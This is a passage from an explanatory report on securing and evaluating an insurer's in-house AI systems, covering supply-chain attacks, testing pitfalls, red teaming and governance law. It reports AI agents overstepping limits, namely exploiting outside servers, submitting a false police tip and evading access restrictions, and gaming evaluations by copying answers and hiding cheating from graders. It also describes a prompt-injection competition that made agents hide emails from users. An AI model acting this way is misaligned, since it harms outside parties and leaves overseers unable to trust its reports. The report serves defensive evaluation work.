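Removing secrets from the build environment would have helped most in March. LiteLLM now runs its tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments. If it had done so earlier, the malicious scanner would have found no publishing key, and the attackers would have needed another way to publish under LiteLLM's name. The insurer can do the same by testing new libraries in the development area that holds no real claims and keeping the key that releases a new model out of that area.

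Restricting outgoing connections would have blocked the first address the March malware tried to send data to, which the attackers had registered the day before. But SOCRadar reports that when the malware couldn't send data there, it created a public project in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the data to it. Build servers usually need access to GitHub, so a list of approved addresses might not have stopped that upload.

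### SBOMs

An SBOM, or software bill of materials, is the equivalent of an AIBOM for an ordinary program. It wouldn't have stopped either attack, but it would have helped companies quickly check whether they were affected. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* describes how the company searched the build logs of more than 50 code projects to find which version of LiteLLM each had installed. With an SBOM for every build, the insurer could search for the two version numbers in minutes.

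A program has to generate the SBOM from what was actually installed, because the team's own list of chosen libraries would omit a copy of LiteLLM that another library brought in. Most SBOMs describe only the finished product. The one for the insurer's claims sorter wouldn't include Trivy, which would only have checked the code, so the team needs a similar list of its build tools. Neither list covers what engineers install on their own laptops.

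### Waiting or patching

A waiting period also delays security fixes. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier, or move to a later verified release. It later disclosed that every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a flaw in the code that checks users' keys. A team that stayed on 1.82.6 was safe from the malware but had a serious vulnerability in its gateway.

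AI makes long delays in upgrading more dangerous. Wiz used Claude Code to search LiteLLM's code for the flaws it reported in September. Attackers can use similar tools on a published patch, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) warns that a public patch can immediately show attackers how to exploit a flaw, before users have had time to upgrade.

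LiteLLM now releases fixes for its most severe flaws privately first, so that some organisations can install them before the details become public. Everyone else stays vulnerable in the meantime, and an attacker who gets into the private registry can use the fixes to work out how to exploit the flaws.

PyPI recommends combining a waiting period with a scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, two common updating tools, skip the wait for security updates by default. This is safer than dropping the wait altogether, because ordinary new releases, like both malicious LiteLLM versions, still have to wait. But an attacker who controls a project could try to present malware as an urgent security fix, so someone should confirm the flaw through a source outside the project.

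A reasonable rule for the insurer is to wait a week before installing ordinary updates and to start work the same day on a flaw that outsiders can exploit. An engineer installs the repaired version on the quarantine machine, compares it with the public source code and tests it before release. If this takes too long, the team can disconnect the vulnerable service or block outside access until the repair is ready. The team has more time to repair a gateway that only the insurer's staff can reach than one on the public internet.

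## What do tests before release fail to show?

After checking its data, downloaded model and libraries, the insurer tests the finished claims sorter on 2,000 claims kept out of training. If the test is sound, a score of 95% is good evidence that the sorter handles ordinary claims well. It is much weaker evidence that the sorter handles rare kinds of claim well, and almost no evidence that it can withstand attackers.

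### Test claims that are also in the training data

If a test claim was also in the training data, the model may have memorized the answer. This is called test-set leakage, and it makes scores too high. It could easily happen at the insurer if a reopened claim gets a second record, because when the team divides the records at random, one record can end up in the training data and the other in the test.

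Suppose 400 of the 2,000 test claims have a copy in the training data. The model sorts 396 of those correctly (99%) and 1,504 of the other 1,600 (94%), for an overall score of 95%. Its accuracy on new claims is 94%, so in 100,000 new claims the insurer would get 6,000 mistakes instead of the 5,000 it expected.

Comparing hashes finds exact copies but misses a reopened claim with one extra letter. It is safer to put all of a customer's claims on the same side of the split, and to test on claims newer than anything in the training data. The test can also leak without copying. If the team trains 20 versions of the model and picks the one with the best test score, part of that version's lead is probably luck. The team can get a fairer score by setting aside a second set of claims and using it only once, on the chosen version.

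These precautions don't help if the labels are wrong. If a dishonest labeller marked one garage's claims as "routine" in both the training and test sets, the test would count the model's poisoned answers as correct. A different person should label the test claims.

The insurer can't search the data used to train its open-weight model, so it can't check whether that data included the test questions in public benchmarks. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, focusing initially on models that handle both images and text. For a claims sorter, the insurer's own unpublished claims are a better test.

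### Averages that hide failures in a small group

Suppose 40 of the 2,000 test claims are about farm vehicles, and the model sorts only 20 of them correctly. It gets 1,880 of the other 1,960 right, so its overall score is still 95%. If it handled farm vehicles as well as everything else, the score would rise by less than one percentage point, too little for anyone looking at the total to notice.

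The team can find this problem by scoring each type of claim separately, but small groups give imprecise results. With 20 correct out of 40, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. That is enough to show that something is wrong, but not to tell whether a new version is slightly better. NIST's report AI 800-3 recommends statistical models that can allow for some questions being harder than others. When tested on results from 22 language models, these statistical models often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. They can't make up for having too few farm claims, so the team may need to collect more.

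A single accuracy figure also gives every mistake the same weight. Sending an honest claim to an investigator wastes an hour or two, but marking a fraudulent one as routine may cost the insurer thousands of pounds.

### What 300 tests without a failure can show

Suppose the team is looking for one kind of serious failure and finds none in 300 tests. If the system fails on a share *p* of claims, the chance that it passes all 300 is

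(1 − p)^300

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. If the true failure rate were higher, the chance of a clean result would be below 5%, so 1% is the 95% upper limit. In general, after *n* tests with no failures, the limit is about 3/*n*. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that.

| Tests with no failures | 95% upper limit | Failures this still allows in 100,000 claims |
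|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The insurer has only 20,000 claims, so it couldn't run the largest of these tests even if it trained on none of them.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that the test claims are a random sample of the claims the system will receive. If the team writes 30 claims and rewords each one ten times, the 300 tests may provide little more information than 30 independent ones. The limit would then be closer to 10%.

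### Attackers who choose their inputs

Even a random sample doesn't limit how often the system could fail under attack. Random claims will almost never contain a rare trigger phrase, but a dishonest garage that discovers one can put it in every estimate. The failure rate on that garage's claims would then be close to 100%. Testing another 3,000 ordinary claims wouldn't help much, so somebody has to try to break the system on purpose, which is called red teaming.

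*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public red-teaming competition with a $40,000 prize pool. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task, and the contestant wrote part of an email, file or web page that the agent would read. The contestant's text had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, leave any sign of it out of its final answer. In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the contestant had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

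The 464 contestants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, so its low average didn't reveal its weaknesses in particular tasks.

A success rate of 0.5% per attempt is still a risk because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and over 99% in 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent, since people differ in skill and learn from their failures. But the contestants kept finding successful attacks at a fairly steady rate, so they don't seem to have been running out of ideas. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT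 models, at least half worked again.

In other ways the competition made attacks easier than usual. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. An attack spread over several turns might succeed more often. The models tested are also about a year old, and newer ones may be more resistant. In a rerun of 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

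*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with attack success rates near 100% across many models and scenarios. In September 2026, Constantin reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that a researcher had made Anthropic's coding agent run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic responded that the agent was working as designed. These figures don't necessarily conflict with the 0.5% for Opus. The 80% is the best result for one researcher's method, while the 0.5% averages good and bad attempts by many people. The insurer should care more about the best attack than the average one, because an attacker will reuse whatever works.

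### Tests of the model without its tools

A good test result in one setting is weak evidence about another. A model may pass a test in which it can only write text and still cause harm once it can send email. Results can also depend on how the model acts. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through screenshots, but 8.9% of the time when it used other software tools.

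The surrounding software can also make a system safer than the model alone. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how often models attacked computer infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. OpenAI had left these safeguards out of the original tests to measure the models' full abilities. That was reasonable, but the insurer also needs to test the exact combination of model, software, instructions and permissions it plans to release. For example, a tester could log in as an ordinary claims handler and try to get the policy assistant to reveal an investigator's notes.

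### Fine-tuning that weakens safety training

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can undo some of this training, even if the new data contains nothing harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks on two older 7-billion-parameter models succeeded more often after fine-tuning on harmless datasets of maths problems, sentiment labels or code. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises some likely reasons: safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small part of the weights, so training on another task can easily disturb it.

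The size of the effect depends on the data. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, fine-tuned three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that ordinary harmless data did comparatively little damage. Examples that taught a model to answer harmless requests it had tended to refuse did much more damage, because the model then became less likely to refuse harmful requests too. An insurer could create such examples by accident. A cautious model may refuse to process claims about arson, poisoning or assault, and fine-tuning on those claims would teach it to answer them.

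General safety tests may miss a loss of safety after fine-tuning. *SafeTune* (2026) includes a case study of a credit-decision assistant fine-tuned on 1,035 past loan decisions. On general tests, its refusal rate fell by only 4 percentage points. But when testers tried to get it to break fair-lending rules, it never refused, and 96% of its answers used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision. This is one case, and the past loan decisions may have been biased, so it isn't clear evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data has this effect. It is still a good reason to write attack tests for the system's actual job.

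If fine-tuning makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, this matters little for the insurer's sorter, which can answer only with one of three categories. It matters more if the insurer fine-tunes the assistant that answers questions about policies. The team should run the same attack questions before and after fine-tuning, including some about insurance, such as a request to reject a claim because of the claimant's religion.

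### Faults in the tests themselves

ExploitGym is a cybersecurity evaluation with 898 tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI reported that 198 of them, or 22%, had not been solved by any model in its internal tests. ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. If all 198 are impossible, the highest possible score is 78%. But some may just be very hard, so a person has to check them before anyone can interpret the score.

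The unsolved tasks also made the evaluation more dangerous. The agents rarely gave up, and they improvised a message board to ask each other for help. About 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 unsolved ones. They were more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them work for longer. An impossible task gives a persistent agent a reason to look for a way out of the test environment, so removing such tasks is a security measure as well as a way to get better scores.

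Agents can also inflate their scores by cheating. Many of OpenAI's agents looked for the answers online instead of finding the weakness themselves. During training, another agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. Some agents tried to hide their cheating from the automatic grader. Testers therefore need to read records of successful runs as well as failed ones.

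Graders make mistakes too. In the planted-instruction competition, a language model scored most of the agents' final answers from 0 to 10, and an attack counted as successful only if it scored above 7 on every criterion. The researchers chose that threshold from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. A different threshold would have changed the success rates.

The most likely fault in the insurer's test is a wrong label. If 3% of the test claims have the wrong category, a perfect model would score 97%. Two experienced handlers could independently sort a sample of 100 test claims, then discuss the ones they disagree on. If they can't decide because a photograph is missing, the claim shouldn't be in the test.

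### Tests that reach real websites

In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, the company described four kinds of behaviour that affected other organisations' systems. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026) lists the models involved:

- Claude Mythos Preview exploited flaws in outside software to run commands on a university's server, in cases where its own tools were limited or a service it needed was unavailable.
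- Claude Haiku 4.5 and a research model submitted sensitive forms on real websites.
- Claude Mythos 5 got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee.
- Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 used link-shortening services to avoid limits on the tool that fetched web pages for them.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Haiku's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out entering personal data, creating accounts, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't clearly rule out submitting forms. One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. On 18 July, the model used it to send a false tip claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam.

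Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task. OpenAI's agents behaved similarly on unsolved tasks. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, which is plausible for the cases it found. But the company took 72 days to discover the false tip and another nine to tell the police. The Hacker News also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents partly filled in 20 visa applications on a US government website.

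Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until further notice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which models broke into real organisations' systems. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but someone had misconfigured the environment. In another earlier incident, testers at the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

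Finding the incidents afterwards was difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests that might have had internet access, but missed a group of tests that had access. It later scanned about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious as the first four. A smaller organisation could avoid most of this work by keeping a list of which tests can reach the internet.

### Changes after the test

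A test result applies to one version of a system. If the insurer rewrites the system's standing instructions, adds a document source or switches to a newer model, the old result may no longer hold. A setting can also matter. In the competition reruns, 30% of attacks worked on Kimi K2 when it reasoned before answering, and 35% when it didn't. A provider that runs the model may also change something without any action by the insurer.

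OpenAI warns that several harmless-looking changes, made days or weeks apart, can combine to open a security gap. It recommends using AI agents to attack a system continuously and check that its protections still work. The insurer could start more cheaply by saving every successful attack and rerunning them all after each change.

The collection has to include difficult attacks, because resisting easy ones shows little about a system's security. None of the competition's successful attacks on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. The collection also needs new attacks, since a developer can train a model to resist the old ones. The competition's organisers now repeat it with new scenarios, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

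### An evaluation plan for the insurer

Much of the official guidance on testing is recent and unfinished. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on a draft until 31 March 2026. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, was open for comment until 6 October. It sets out a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own goals. A guide to good practice from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, omits both red teaming and tests of agents. An organisation that follows only a benchmark guide could therefore complete every step without testing how its system withstands attack.

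The insurer could use the following plan for both its claims sorter and its policy assistant.

1. **Write down the threat.** For example, a garage that sends 30 claims a month wants the insurer to pay inflated estimates without an investigation. It can write anything it likes in an estimate, but it has no account on the insurer's systems. This tells the testers what to try and what access they should have.

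2. **Set the pass marks before testing.** The insurer might require 95% confidence that the model sorts no more than 1% of ordinary fraudulent claims as routine. It could then allow no failures in 300 tests, one in 475 or two in 630. The team has to choose one of these in advance, because if it keeps adding claims until the result looks good, the 95% no longer holds. Attack tests need a different rule, such as delaying release if any attack exposes another customer's data.

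3. **Protect the test data.** The team keeps the most recent claims for testing, has a second person label them and stores them where the training pipeline can't read them. It checks the results for each type of claim as well as the total.

4. **Use testers who didn't build the system.** Builders tend to test the uses they had in mind. The testers need the design documents, enough time and a manager who isn't responsible for the release date. A small company could hire a contractor or borrow people from another team.

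5. **Attack the whole system.** The testers use the release version with its real instructions, search index, tools and permissions. They plant instructions in repair estimates and try to reach files that their accounts shouldn't open. Since a model's answers vary, they run each attack at least ten times. A single run would miss an attack that works 20% of the time in four cases out of five, but ten runs would miss it only about 11% of the time.

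6. **Make the test environment safe.** The testers use invented customers, temporary credentials and copies of the tools, including an email tool that records messages without sending them. The network blocks the internet, and the instructions tell the agent to stop and report when it can't finish a task. Instructions alone aren't enough, so software should also watch for escape attempts. The system in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

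7. **Decide what triggers a retest.** A new model or new fine-tuning data calls for the full set of tests, and so does a new tool or wider permissions. After a small change to the standing instructions, the team can rerun the saved attacks and a few hundred ordinary claims, then do the full set if anything gets worse. It should also retest every three months even if nobody has knowingly changed anything, because the provider or the attackers may have.

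## Who should approve an in-house AI system, and what do laws and standards require?

A failed test won't stop a release unless someone has the authority to delay it. Organisational red flags that suggest approval isn't working are an incomplete list of AI projects, no named owner, a pilot that staff already depend on, exceptions with no end date, and builders who approve their own work.

### Projects missing from the list

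An organisation can only review the AI systems it knows about. Public auditors provide the best evidence on this, because they check records instead of asking managers for their opinions. The trade publication MeriTalk summarises an audit of the US Department of Agriculture, which requires a formal security approval for every IT system. Of 82 AI uses in operation, 73 had no approval and two more lacked required documents, so seven, or about 9%, had both an approval and the required documents. The department compiled the list of 82 by asking its staff once a year, and the auditors couldn't tell whether it was complete.

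GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the US tax agency's list also omitted some uses of AI. In Australia, the Audit Office of New South Wales' *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) covers ten agencies that make significant use of AI or have the potential to. All ten had a register, but four included only systems that had gone through the state's formal AI assessment, so those registers can't be used to find systems that skipped it.

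Companies seem to have similar trouble keeping their lists accurate. *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), a survey by the security research firm IANS, found that 60% of organisations keep a formal register of approved AI tools, but only 23% periodically recheck their inventory.

The insurer's register should give each system's purpose, owner, data, model version, permissions, last approval and next review. To find projects that nobody reported, someone can compare it with cloud bills, the keys that the vault has issued and network logs. The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many projects are still missing:

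total projects ≈ (projects on list A × projects on list B) ÷ projects on both

Suppose staff report 20 projects, 15 appear in cloud bills, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The insurer knows of 25, so about five are probably missing from both lists. The formula assumes that a project's chance of appearing on one list doesn't depend on whether it is on the other. A project that uses a free website may appear on neither, so the true number could be higher.

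### Owners, pilots and exceptions

ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in these fields. When asked who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm, 20% said they didn't know and 28% named the board or executives. Some respondents may not have known what their colleagues had agreed. But an engineer who discovers a problem on a weekend needs the name and phone number of a specific person, which an answer like "the board" doesn't provide.

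A pilot often becomes a production system without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a data scientist tries the claims sorter with three handlers for a month. The handlers' colleagues ask for access, and by autumn 40 handlers rely on a system that still runs under the data scientist's own account. The New South Wales auditors found that assessments were missing particularly from projects that began before the assessment rules took effect. The insurer can prevent this by giving every pilot a maximum number of users, an end date and keys that expire on that date, so that the system stops unless someone has approved it by then.

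Exceptions need the same treatment. A safe exception has a written reason, a temporary safeguard, a named person who accepted the risk, and a date when the extra access ends automatically. Microsoft's exposed storage link stayed open because somebody had extended its expiry date to 2051, and LiteLLM had relaxed its release rule only days before attackers published their October version. Organisations are also slow to fix weaknesses they already know about. In New South Wales, 42% of the latest findings on internal controls repeated earlier ones, up from 33% a year before, although most of these were unrelated to AI.

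Reliable figures on how often builders approve their own work are harder to find. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, recommends in its *Quality management system guideline* that a system's testers not be the people who designed or developed it, whatever the size of the company.

### Five roles

The insurer could divide the work as follows:

| Role | Who might do it | What this person decides |
|---|---|---|
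| System owner | Head of claims | What the system is for, who may use it and when to retire it |
| Data owner | Manager responsible for claims records | Which data the project may use, and for how long |
| Security reviewer | Member of the security team | Whether the evidence at each checkpoint is good enough |
| Independent tester | Colleague from another team, or a contractor | Which attacks to try, and whether the system passed |
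| Risk acceptor | Chief operating officer | Whether the remaining risk is worth taking |

In AESIA's own table, the chief data officer or the system owner manages both the data and the risks. This is practical in a small company, but a system owner usually wants the release to go ahead and may underestimate the risk. The risk acceptor should therefore be someone who would answer for a loss and doesn't depend on the release date.

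A small company can still separate the most important duties with three people. One builds and owns the system and looks after its data, another reviews and tests it, and a third accepts the risk.

The risk acceptor needs a concrete statement to sign, because "medium risk" could mean almost anything. Suppose the insurer receives 500 fraudulent claims a year, averaging £4,000 each, and its tests support an upper limit of 1% on the share of ordinary fraudulent claims that the model sorts as routine. The statement could then put the expected loss at up to five claims, or £20,000, a year. It should add that this figure excludes losses from a garage deliberately attacking the system, and describe the results of the attack tests.

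### Who may stop a release or a running job

Stopping a system should take less authority than starting it. The insurer's data owner, security reviewer and tester could each block a release. Only the risk acceptor could overrule them, in writing, and only if the release would be legal. Once a system was running, the engineer on call could pause it without asking anyone, but the system owner and the security reviewer would both have to approve a restart.

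A pause is often cheap. If the insurer's training job runs on machines that cost £40 an hour, a three-hour pause wastes £120, and the job can resume from its last snapshot. Losing £120 to a false alarm is better than spending a night arguing about whether the alarm is real. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts reflects the same reasoning.

Pausing the live sorter is harder. If it sorts 400 claims a day and a handler can sort 50, the insurer needs eight handlers to replace it. A manager who doesn't have them will hesitate to stop the system, even if the policy allows it. The insurer needs to decide in advance who will do the work, or which claims can wait.

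In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% thought it would take an hour or less, and 7% thought longer. A drill might prove many of these estimates wrong. ISACA later published a comment that organisations need clear decision authority, fallback options and tested procedures in addition to an acceptable-use policy.

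The insurer's procedure should specify which service to switch off, which keys to cancel and which logs to save. If the system is an agent, switching off the model may not be enough, because emails or payments it has already requested could still be waiting in another program. The team should practise the whole procedure, including having handlers take over.

### How deep the review should be

Giving every project a full review would waste time on harmless ones and leave less for the dangerous ones. The insurer could score each project from 1 to 3 on three questions:

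| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sensitive is the data? | Public or invented | Internal documents | Customers' claims, medical notes, credentials |
| How much can the system do alone? | It suggests, and a person decides | It acts, but staff can easily undo the result | It takes actions that are hard to undo |
| How bad could a failure be? | Wasted time | A loss the insurer can put right | Serious injury, a very large loss or unlawful discrimination |

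The highest score determines who approves the project. At level 1, the owner registers it and a colleague goes through a short checklist. Level 2 adds a security review and independent tests. At level 3, the testers also attack the whole system, and the risk acceptor has to sign.

Averaging the scores would hide serious risks. An agent that reads only public manuals but can delete the company's servers might score 1, 3 and 3. The average is about 2.3, which rounds down to a level 2 review, even though one mistake could shut down the business.

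Using the highest score would put most of an insurer's projects at level 3, because almost everything it builds uses customers' data. Reviewers can still use the individual scores to divide their time. The claims sorter might score 3 for data but 2 for autonomy and harm. It would then get the strictest checks on access, logging and leaks, and ordinary checks on the rest.

The scores also have to change with the system. If the insurer lets the sorter pay routine claims automatically, its autonomy score may rise to 3 even though the model is the same.

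### Laws that apply to in-house systems

As of December 2026, data-protection law applies to most projects that use customer records, but the EU's new security requirements for AI systems do not apply yet.

| EU law | Whom it binds | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that handle personal data | Already applies |
| AI Act, duties on data governance and cybersecurity | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I |
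| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected products sold in the EU | As adopted in 2024: some reporting duties from 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |

Under the GDPR, the insurer needs a legal basis for training on its 20,000 claims, may use only the data it needs, and has to protect that data in proportion to the risk. Health information, such as medical notes, has extra protection. If the project is likely to create a high risk for the people in the data, the insurer has to assess the project's impact before starting. These duties cover every copy of the claims, including test sets and logs, and the AI Act doesn't replace them. A British insurer with no EU business falls outside the AI Act but has to follow Britain's version of the GDPR.

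An organisation can't avoid the AI Act by building a system only for itself. Under the Act's definitions (European Commission, *Article 3*), an organisation is a "provider" if it develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the organisation's own use. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research and development (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but a pilot that sorts real claims would be hard to describe that way.

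The strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not the sorting of motor or home claims, so the insurer's sorter is probably not high-risk. The same model would be high-risk if the insurer used it to set health insurance prices.

For high-risk systems, Article 10 covers where training and test data came from and how people labelled and cleaned it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* requires providers to take cybersecurity measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The European Commission's *Article 17* also requires providers to have a documented quality management system that sets out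 the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Financial institutions can meet most of that duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law, but they still need the parts on risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for Annex III systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A high-risk system already in service when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This gives companies a reason to release a system early and then avoid improving it. The insurer would be unwise to do that, because its system could be attacked before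 the duties begin.

One part of the new regulation already applies. As an exception, it allows organisations to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias in an AI system, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate. The organisation must pseudonymise the sensitive data, document who can access it and delete it once it has corrected the bias. It also can't let other parties access the data, which may rule out sending it to an outside testing company.

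The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover a sorter that only the insurer uses. It would apply if the insurer sold the sorter as software for other companies to install. The insurer would then have to design the product securely, handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates. If the product were a high-risk AI system, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements would count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its official declaration of conformity covers them.

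In the United States, some large AI companies have made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. These apply only to the companies that made them, so they create no duties for an organisation like the insurer.

### Standards and certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a voluntary international standard for managing AI. An organisation that follows it sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, chooses controls and explains any it leaves out. It also audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside certification body can check this work and issue a certificate, usually valid for three years with a shorter audit each year.

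A certificate is evidence that auditors sampled the organisation's records and found a working management process. It doesn't show that a particular model is free of backdoors or that nobody has altered its training data. An organisation could follow its process correctly, record a serious risk and accept it.

A certificate's scope matters just as much. If a supplier offers the insurer a fraud-detection service but its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only its customer-support chatbot, the certificate is little use to the insurer. A reviewer should check the scope, the expiry date, whether a national accreditation body recognises the certifier, and which controls the supplier left out.

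ETSI's baseline standard deals more directly with security. It includes the documented risk assessments, separate development environments and independent security tests described earlier, so an engineer can check a particular system against it. It is also voluntary, unless a customer or regulator requires it. The insurer could use ISO/IEC 42001 to organise responsibilities across the company and ETSI's standard to review each system.

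Meeting either standard does not prove compliance with the AI Act. European standards bodies are writing separate standards for that. In July, BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) announced the publication of the first, which covers quality management under Article 17. The law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* explains that its legal value depends on whether the EU has cited it in the Official Journal, so a company should check for that citation before relying on it. The draft listed in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* covers the same attacks as Article 15 and should help companies decide which measures are "appropriate".

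### Contracts with suppliers

A supplier that runs the model, stores the data or labels the claims can undo much of the insurer's own work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises organisations to raise security requirements with suppliers early and put them in the contract. Its guidance mentions audit rights, limits on training with the customer's data, continuity and an agreed division of responsibilities. The insurer's contract could include these terms:

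- The insurer may inspect the supplier's controls or receive a recent report from an independent auditor. A large cloud provider will rarely let a small customer inspect its buildings, so the report is often the realistic option. It should cover the service that the insurer actually uses.
- The supplier tells the insurer about a suspected breach within 24 hours, even if the investigation isn't finished. The GDPR, as adopted, gives the insurer 72 hours after it becomes aware of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The insurer can't protect its customers while it is waiting to hear.
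- The supplier may not train any model on the insurer's prompts, documents or corrections. The clause should also cover "service improvement", a vague phrase that could include training, and it should apply to the supplier's own subcontractors.
- The supplier gives notice before it changes or withdraws the model, so that the insurer has time to repeat its tests.
- The supplier deletes the insurer's data when the contract ends, including copies in logs and backups, and confirms this in writing.

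The contract should describe the division of responsibilities in the most detail, because each side may assume the other is doing a task. For a model behind an API, the provider would normally protect the weights and repair its own servers. The insurer would protect its own keys, decide which documents reach the model and check each user's permissions. The contract should also state who keeps the logs and who can stop the service at night.

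Once its high-risk rules apply, the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with suppliers of models, tools and other components, specifying the information, access and help the provider needs to comply. The 2026 regulation made violations of this rule punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, except for those supplying general-purpose AI models. It isn't clear how a company that downloads an open-weight language model would get its publisher to sign such an agreement.

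A contract also can't undo a breach. Suppliers often limit their liability to the fees a customer has paid, which may be far less than the cost of 20,000 exposed claims. So even with a good contract, the insurer should send a supplier only the data that supplier needs.

### Whether approval drives staff to unapproved tools

Critics of formal approval argue that it makes security worse. If a review takes three months, a team with a deadline may paste claims into a public chatbot or pay for a service with a personal card, without any security review.

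The Western Standard reports that Ontario's auditor general found provincial government staff had accessed hundreds of unsafe AI websites. This supports the part of the argument that says staff use unsafe tools, but it doesn't show that slow approval drove them to it, since they might have visited the same sites if there had been no rules.

Supporters of formal approval cite a survey of 300 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance and Google Cloud. SecurityBrief's *Strong AI governance drives faster secure adoption* (2025) reports that organisations with more mature oversight adopted advanced AI systems faster. The word "drives" in the title overstates this correlation. A large budget and skilled staff may help a company with both, and a company that already uses a lot of AI has more reason to write rules for it. The survey does suggest that organisations can have mature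 oversight and still adopt AI quickly.

A better response is to make the approved route quick. If teams at the insurer propose 12 projects a month and the reviewers have time for eight full reviews, the backlog grows by four a month. After six months, 24 projects are waiting, which is three months of work. If half the proposals are low-risk and can be reviewed in a tenth of the time, the monthly workload falls to the equivalent of 6.6 full reviews (6 + 6 × 0.1), and no backlog builds up.

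The insurer can also offer an approved chatbot that is good enough for everyday work, and give staff a few months to report existing projects without punishment. Some people will still bypass the rules, but technical limits reduce the damage they can do. For example, if the machine that holds the claims can't connect to outside websites, nobody can use it to send claims to an outside chatbot.

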